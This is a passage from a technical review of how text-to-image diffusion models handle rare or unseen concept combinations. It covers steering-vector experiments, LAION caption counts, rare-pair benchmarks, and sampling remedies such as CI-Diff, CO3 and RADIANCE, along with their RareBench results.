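| Closest training combination | 6.5% | 1.5% |
| Starting image only | 0.0% | 20.2% |
| Blend of prototypes, weights frozen | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| The same, plus extra trained weights | 76.3% | 24.7% |

For the digits, the starting image was useless without the prototypes, so the trained model contributed a lot. For the faces, the starting image alone gave a higher F1 score than the blend with frozen weights. The blend had much better precision (74.5% versus 48.2%) but covered fewer of the real faces. The extra weights in the last row improved both scores, but that version trains them on generated pictures, so its results can't show what the frozen model could do.

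These results also don't settle whether the models already had the ability. The starting image already shows the missing combination, and the researchers note that the digit prototypes had the right digit and both right colours. The search may have only preserved what was in the image. The models also took one label per training combination, so an unseen combination had no label, and there was no ordinary prompt that could have failed to produce it.

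Wang and colleagues gave the digit model one picture of a pink digit on a black background and one on a white background. Neither had appeared in training, where all the backgrounds were dark. The method reproduced the black background, but for the white one the prototypes drifted back to dark backgrounds and the samples became speckled noise. A picture of the target was therefore not enough when the model had learned nothing close to it. The test used only two images and gave no success rates, but like the caption experiments, it suggests that target pictures can't make up for everything a network lacks.

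### Directions from contrasting prompts

Researchers can find a steering direction from prompts alone, without target pictures. To find a direction for blue, they can run the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the word "blue", record the activations inside the network and average the differences. Adding that average to the activations for another prompt should make the picture bluer. Researchers use this method on large generators, but they know too little about those generators' training data to confirm that a requested combination was absent from it.

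The experiments by Park and colleagues are the clearest evidence that a direction of this general kind can produce a combination known to be missing from the training data. They derived their directions from the network's responses to requests for extreme colours and sizes. However, colour and size were not tied to each other in their data.

With tied concepts, contrasting prompts run into a problem. With $a$ again for the contribution of the back colour and $b$ for that of the back shape, comparing the training captions for a blue circle and a red square gives

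$$(a_{\text{blue}} + b_{\text{circle}}) - (a_{\text{red}} + b_{\text{square}}) = (a_{\text{blue}} - a_{\text{red}}) + (b_{\text{circle}} - b_{\text{square}})$$

The difference always includes a change of shape as well as colour. Comparing "blue square" with "red square" would avoid the change of shape, but adding the difference between their activations to the activations for "red square" only gives the activations for "blue square", the prompt that already failed.

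An experimenter could still add two or three times the difference, as Park and colleagues did with their colours. Or they could take the direction for blue from the front shape, where captions pair blue with every shape, and apply it to the words for the back shape. Because neither test uses a picture of a blue square at the back, success with either would be strong evidence that the network had learned to separate the tied concepts. There seem to be no published results for either test. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call for steering methods that need no target images, though mainly because such images may be hard to find.

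### Experiments that would decide the matter

Even when a vector is fitted to target pictures, a few more tests could separate what the vector supplies from what the network learned. The easiest is to reuse the finished vector with other shapes at the back, such as blue triangles, and with a different shape in front. For example, one could fit a vector to blue squares behind red circles, add it to a prompt for a blue square behind a green triangle, and check whether a red circle appears.

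Using fewer target pictures would show how much the vector takes from them. With a single picture, the vector might reproduce that picture's layout every time. If the shapes instead appear in many different positions, the network must be supplying the variation. This test would require measuring where the shapes appear, because the classifiers behind the usual accuracy score check only colours and shapes.

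The optimiser could also adjust only the strengths of ten or so directions taken from the network's responses to familiar captions, instead of all 5,120 numbers in the vector. Ten numbers can hold far less information about the target. If this restricted vector worked nearly as well as the full one, most of the success would have to come from directions the network already used.

Repeating the search on copies of a model saved during training would add the comparison that made the circle experiments convincing. If a vector works equally well on a barely trained network, it can't be evidence of a learned ability. If the vector and the small interventions of Park and colleagues first start to work at the same point in training, that would suggest they depend on the same thing.

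The most direct test is to steer toward a concept absent from the training data, a case Sethi and colleagues deliberately excluded from their tests of new pairings. One model would train on the tied data, a second on data with blue only at the front, and a third on data with no blue. For each model, researchers would fit a vector to the same pictures of a blue square behind a red circle.

If the model trained without any blue did as well as the one trained on the tied data, the target pictures would be enough to explain the success, and successful steering would be little evidence of what the network had learned. Existing results suggest that it would do worse, because even with steering vectors made from pictures of the target, the white background failed and no method could produce some concepts in new positions. The gap between the two models would measure how much training on blue had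 contributed. The model trained with blue only at the front would show whether that contribution came from the front shapes or from the blue circles at the back.

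## Rare combinations in large pre-trained image generators

It is almost impossible to prove that a pairing is missing from billions of web images. A purple panda, for example, might appear in a cartoon or a toy catalogue whose caption mentions neither the panda nor the colour. *RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as rare if its probability in the training data is close to zero, but researchers can't tell from this definition which prompts qualify. Experiments on large generators therefore test rare combinations, while strict out-of-distribution tests need a controlled dataset.

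### What caption counts can show

LAION's approximately two billion English captions give a rough idea of how rare something is. In the counts that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used, about 52,000 captions contain "beaker". More than 3.45 million contain "walking", but only about one in 3,400 of those contains "walking left" or "walking right".

Such counts can be too low or too high. They miss "walking to the left", captions in other languages, and anything a caption leaves out, but they include sentences such as "years of walking left him tired". Counting captions that contain both "panda" and "purple" would include "a panda on a purple cushion", which doesn't describe a purple panda. Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION, so even an accurate count for the whole collection would not be exact for the model's training data.

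The counts do help show whether a concept needs a minimum share of the training images or a minimum number, which the experiments with small models left open. In the experiments with shapes, accuracy fell steeply when a concept appeared in less than about 1% of images. "Walking" appears in less than 0.2% of LAION's English captions, yet Stable Diffusion readily draws people walking. So the 1% threshold can't apply to large generators as a percentage, though a minimum number of images might.

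### Steering Stable Diffusion toward three targets

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues chose three targets that seemed to match the problems they had studied in small models. Beakers are scarce in the captions, walking direction is rarely mentioned, and rainbows are almost always in colour. For each target, they fitted a prompt-space vector for Stable Diffusion v1.5 to 200 pictures in only 13 optimisation steps. They then compared 50 images made with and without the vector, starting from the same random noise.

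The beaker vector worked best. With it, some starting noise that had produced unrelated pictures gave transparent cylinders with measurement markings, while pictures that already showed a beaker hardly changed. The vector for walking left was unreliable, as described earlier.

The results for a black-and-white rainbow varied most. Some images showed a grey arc, while others had no rainbow or a coloured one. A few resembled woodgrain, perhaps because both patterns have light and dark bands. Without its colours, a rainbow has little to distinguish it from other striped arcs, so this may be a harder test than separating blue from circles. The researchers suspect that black-and-white rainbows are scarce in the training data, but they give no count.

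The paper shows seven examples per target and reports no success rates. Its main text shows one steered picture per target and describes a clear improvement, but the larger set in the appendix is more mixed.

The target pictures came from ImageNet (a large photograph collection), DALL-E (another image generator), and Stable Diffusion itself. The researchers don't say which pictures they used for which target. If Stable Diffusion supplied correct pictures of a target, it could already draw that target at least occasionally, so steering would have made an existing ability more reliable.

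### Common and rare pairs

Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* The title refers to Bertrand Russell's turkey, which expects to be fed every morning because it always has been, until the farmer kills it. The study used 113 rare pairs of concepts from LC-Mis, an earlier collection of unusual combinations. The language model Gemini-3-Pro supplied a common counterpart for each pair and wrote the prompts for both. Another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then scored the images from 0 to 1 according to whether both concepts were present and correctly related.

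| Model | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Z-image | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| BAGEL | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Show-o2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

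All ten models scored lower on the rare pairs, by an average of 0.12. Lei and colleagues conclude that the models have a limited ability to recombine concepts. But scores of 0.80 to 0.90 are still high, and the drop doesn't resemble the failure of prompts in the small models with tied concepts. An image with only one of the two requested concepts can earn partial credit, so the scores aren't success rates. Rare pairs may also be harder to draw for reasons other than rarity, such as two shapes that fit together awkwardly.

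BAGEL-CoT is a variant of BAGEL that reasons in text before it generates an image. Its performance drops only about half as much as BAGEL's on rare pairs, which suggests that part of BAGEL's difficulty is in planning the image from the prompt.

The automated judge adds some uncertainty because it may be less reliable on the rare pairs than on the common ones. On 1,000 images from the researchers' main test, its agreement with people was 0.760, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Two human raters agreed with each other at 0.85. On images meant to contradict everyday knowledge, agreement between people and the automated judges fell to between 0.577 and 0.698.

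The main test has 1,092 scenarios in which a law of nature or society changes. In one version of each scenario, the prompt states both the new law and its visible result. Replacing the names of key objects or attributes in these prompts with descriptions improved every model's score, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, rising from 0.42 to 0.51, still far below its 0.81 on scenarios that follow the real laws. Familiar names seem to lead the models to produce familiar pictures, but this explains only a small part of the gap in scores.

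All ten models are open and date from 2025. Lei and colleagues tested commercial generators on the altered laws but not on the 113 pairs. With the same judge and the results spelled out in the prompt, Nano Banana Pro scored 0.67 under the altered laws, compared with 0.44 for the best open model. Nano Banana Pro had scored 0.95 under the real laws.

Newer commercial generators may do better still. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests several, including GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2, and the stronger version of GPT-Image-2.5 beats GPT-Image-1 on nearly every measure. The paper tests changes to existing images, not how well these models draw rare pairs from a prompt, but its results are a good reason not to assume that failures from 2024 or 2025 persist.

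### A mouse chasing a cat

Some rare requests combine concepts that often appear together but give them unusual roles. RoleBench, the benchmark in *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, covers ten actions, including chasing, riding, carrying and feeding. For each action, it includes a common scene, such as a cat chasing a mouse, and the same scene with the roles reversed.

The proposed remedy, ReBind, breaks the reversed scene into two or three pairs of intermediate scenes. One scene in each pair shows the mouse in its new role with a different partner, such as a mouse chasing a boy or a piece of cheese. The other shows the cat in its new role, such as a dog chasing a cat. Only the pairing of the two animals then remains new. In the terms of the small experiments, this turns a positional gap into a compositional one, which the models handled better in the icon experiments.

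Older results show that failures on these prompts aren't always reversals. *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) sorts SDXL's mistakes on "a mouse chasing a cat" by type. Twelve images had a missing object, seven showed the wrong direction, three had no interaction and two had the roles reversed. After fine-tuning on a balanced set of pictures showing each animal chasing the other, missing objects fell from twelve to four, but reversed roles rose from two to six. The model got better at including both animals but didn't reliably learn which one should chase the other.

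DALL-E 3 had similar trouble with less strange scenes. It drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 attempts but did much worse on "a cat chasing a dog". These results come from models of that period and are weak evidence about the commercial generators of late 2026.

### Amplifying the unusual word

If a model responds to an unusual word but too weakly, a sampling program can strengthen the response without retraining the model. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called CI-Diff. For "a hairy octopus", it works as follows:

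1. Write a second prompt without the unusual attribute, here "an octopus".
2. At each denoising step, run the network with the rare prompt, the common prompt and an empty prompt. Call its three noise estimates $\varepsilon_{\text{rare}}$, $\varepsilon_{\text{common}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\varnothing}$.
3. Combine the rare and empty estimates by ordinary classifier-free guidance, with strength $s$.
4. Add the difference between the rare and common estimates, with strength $r$.
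5. During the middle 80% of the process, also guide the picture with the outline of an ordinary octopus, so that the hair doesn't destroy its shape.

Without the outline, the combined estimate is

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{rare}}-\varepsilon_{\varnothing}) + r\,(\varepsilon_{\text{rare}}-\varepsilon_{\text{common}})$$

The effect is easier to see after rearranging the terms:

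$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + s\,(\varepsilon_{\text{common}}-\varepsilon_{\varnothing}) + (s+r)\,(\varepsilon_{\text{rare}}-\varepsilon_{\text{common}})$$

The first difference is what "an octopus" adds to an empty prompt, and the second is what "hairy" adds to "an octopus". If $s$ and $r$ are both 5, the octopus keeps a weight of 5 while the hair gets a weight of 10.

Jiang and colleagues describe this in terms of causal inference, as blocking the bias that ties octopuses to smooth skin. The formula amplifies whatever response to "hairy" is left, but it doesn't remove the bias, since all three estimates come from the same biased network. If the network didn't respond to the word at all, the difference would be zero and no value of $r$ would help.

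The method also worked, though less well, when the common prompt was unrelated, such as "a car", or empty. With an empty prompt, the added term only strengthens classifier-free guidance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from following the whole prompt more closely, or from the outline, rather than from isolating the unusual attribute.

Results were best on average with $r$ = 5, while at $r$ = 9 the octopus lost its form. Requests for an unusual shape did best with $r$ = 1, possibly because the outline of an ordinary object interferes with the requested shape.

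### Other ways to correct the sampler

Rare-to-Frequent produces an unusual attribute by using a prompt for a more familiar object that has it. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, a language model might pair "a bearded apple" with "a bearded person". The sampler uses the familiar prompt to establish the beard and returns to the original prompt at selected steps. Other features of the substitute can remain in the image, such as human features on the apple. The choice of substitute also affects the result. *ADAPT* (2026), a later method of the same kind, worked better with substitutes written by GPT-4o than with ones selected by people.

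Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Steer Away from Mode Collisions*, address prompts in which one concept crowds out another. Their method, CO3, favours pictures that fit the full prompt much better than they fit any of its parts. For "a cat and a dog", its main correction replaces the noise estimate for the full prompt with

$$2\,\varepsilon_{\text{cat and dog}} - w_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{cat}} - w_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{dog}}, \qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

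before applying classifier-free guidance. This equals the original estimate plus its difference from a weighted average of the two single-animal estimates. CO3 therefore amplifies what the full prompt adds to simpler ones, much as CI-Diff does. It gives the larger weight to whichever animal currently dominates, and it acts only during the first fifth of the denoising steps.

RADIANCE guides image generation with reference pictures. For "a zebra striped rock", the base model first draws a rock and a zebra-striped pattern separately. At each step, CLIP then compares the emerging image with both references. If the stripes are fading early on, the sampler pushes the image toward the striped reference and away from the rock. Later, it does the reverse if the rock is fading. This requires IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets a generator take pictures as prompts. With the checks running in parallel,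 an image takes 9.3 seconds instead of 7.4.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues had called for steering without target pictures. A related method, *DOS* (Byun, Park and colleagues, 2025), does this by adding vectors to the encoded text to keep two objects apart. One kind of vector is the difference between the encodings of the two objects' names. Another is the difference between the encodings of phrases such as "a deer separated from a sea turtle" and "a deer mixed with a sea turtle". For pairs whose usual backgrounds differ, such as land and sea, *DOS* raised the success rate from 46.0% to 68.5% on SDXL and from 78.0% to 85.5% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

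### How much the remedies help

Most of these methods were tested on RareBench, a set of prompts such as "a horned elephant" and "a banana shaped bottle". *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) describes it as 320 prompts, 40 in each of eight categories. For the scores in the table, a language model rated the images out of 100. The figures from Jiang and colleagues are averages of their results for the eight categories.

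| Method | Base model | Score without it | Score with it | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-to-Frequent | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 61.5 | 75.7 | its developers, reprinted by Ni and colleagues |
| Rare-to-Frequent | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 81.7 | Ni and colleagues |
| Rare-to-Frequent | Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 73.6 | 75.1 | Jiang and colleagues |
| RADIANCE | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 75.9 | 84.7 | Ni and colleagues |
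| CI-Diff | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 79.1 | 88.4 | Jiang and colleagues |
| CI-Diff | SDXL | 65.0 | 71.3 | Jiang and colleagues |

Without any remedy, Stable Diffusion 3.0 scores 61.5 in one paper and 73.6 in another, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. CI-Diff's score of 88.4 is therefore not evidence that it beats RADIANCE, which scores 84.7. Both gain about nine points over the same base model.

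Rare-to-Frequent gains 14 points in its developers' test but only 1.5 when Jiang and colleagues run it on the same base model. The judges and settings may differ between the two tests, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than a competitor's. The gains that Ni, Jiang and their colleagues report for their own methods also need an independent check. They tried out settings on RareBench, the same benchmark they use to report results, which can make a method look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

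Dutta and colleagues tested CO3 with SDXL on the three RareBench categories that involve several objects. They evaluated the images using ImageReward, an automated measure, and ratings by eleven people on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prompts | ImageReward, SDXL | ImageReward, CO3 | People, SDXL | People, CO3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects side by side | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Objects in a relation | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
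| Complex scenes | 1.19 | 1.22 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The CO3 paper says that its method consistently matches or beats the best alternatives, but on relations the automated score fell while the human ratings rose. On complex scenes, the automated score rose slightly and the human ratings fell slightly. Only the first row shows a gain on both measures.

Newer base models have improved results at least as much as the remedies have. In figures compiled by Ni and colleagues, Stable Diffusion without any remedy scores 33.9 in version 1.5, 61.5 in version 3.0 and 75.9 in version 3.5. Version 3.0 with Rare-to-Frequent scores about the same as version 3.5 without it. Either better training has made rare pairings less difficult, or the newer models have seen more of them.

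### What the base models could already do

These remedies leave the base model's weights unchanged and, unlike the steering experiments on tied concepts, use no pictures of the requested combination. Their successes are therefore better evidence that the combination came from the network itself.

The methods still differ in what they supply to the generator. CI-Diff adds a simpler prompt, two strengths and the outline of an ordinary object. None of these contains hair, so if a hairy octopus appears, the hair must come from the network's own response to the word "hairy". CO3 supplies even less, since it uses only parts of the original prompt. Rare-to-Frequent uses a language model to identify what usually has a beard, and its success suggests that the generator can move a beard from one object to another. RADIANCE supplies pictures of the separate parts, but the same generator drew them, so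 it could already draw each part.

The base models' scores suggest that they can often produce the combinations without any remedy. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. For such a model, a remedy mainly reduces the number of attempts a user needs.

These results can't show whether the model is recombining concepts or recalling rare examples. If its training data included a few drawings of hairy octopuses, amplifying the word "hairy" could make the model follow those drawings more closely. Running CI-Diff on a small model with known gaps in its training data would distinguish between the two. For the tied shapes, the rare prompt could be "a blue square behind a red circle" and the common one "a square behind a red circle". Success would show that the network had learned a usable response to "blue" even though its training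 data contained no blue squares at the back.

Relations between objects remain difficult for all four methods. RADIANCE scores 63.1 on them, its lowest result among the eight RareBench categories, and Rare-to-Frequent scores 64.4. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which determines the layout early in denoising. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Rare-to-Frequent lowered the score for relations from 72.0 to 63.0, and CI-Diff raised it by only 2.5 points on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 14.5 points for unusual actions. Spatial relations were also the hardest property to recombine in MOSAIC's controlled scenes. Strengthening a neglected word can add a missing attribute, such as hair on an octopus, but it doesn't specify which of two animals is chasing the other.
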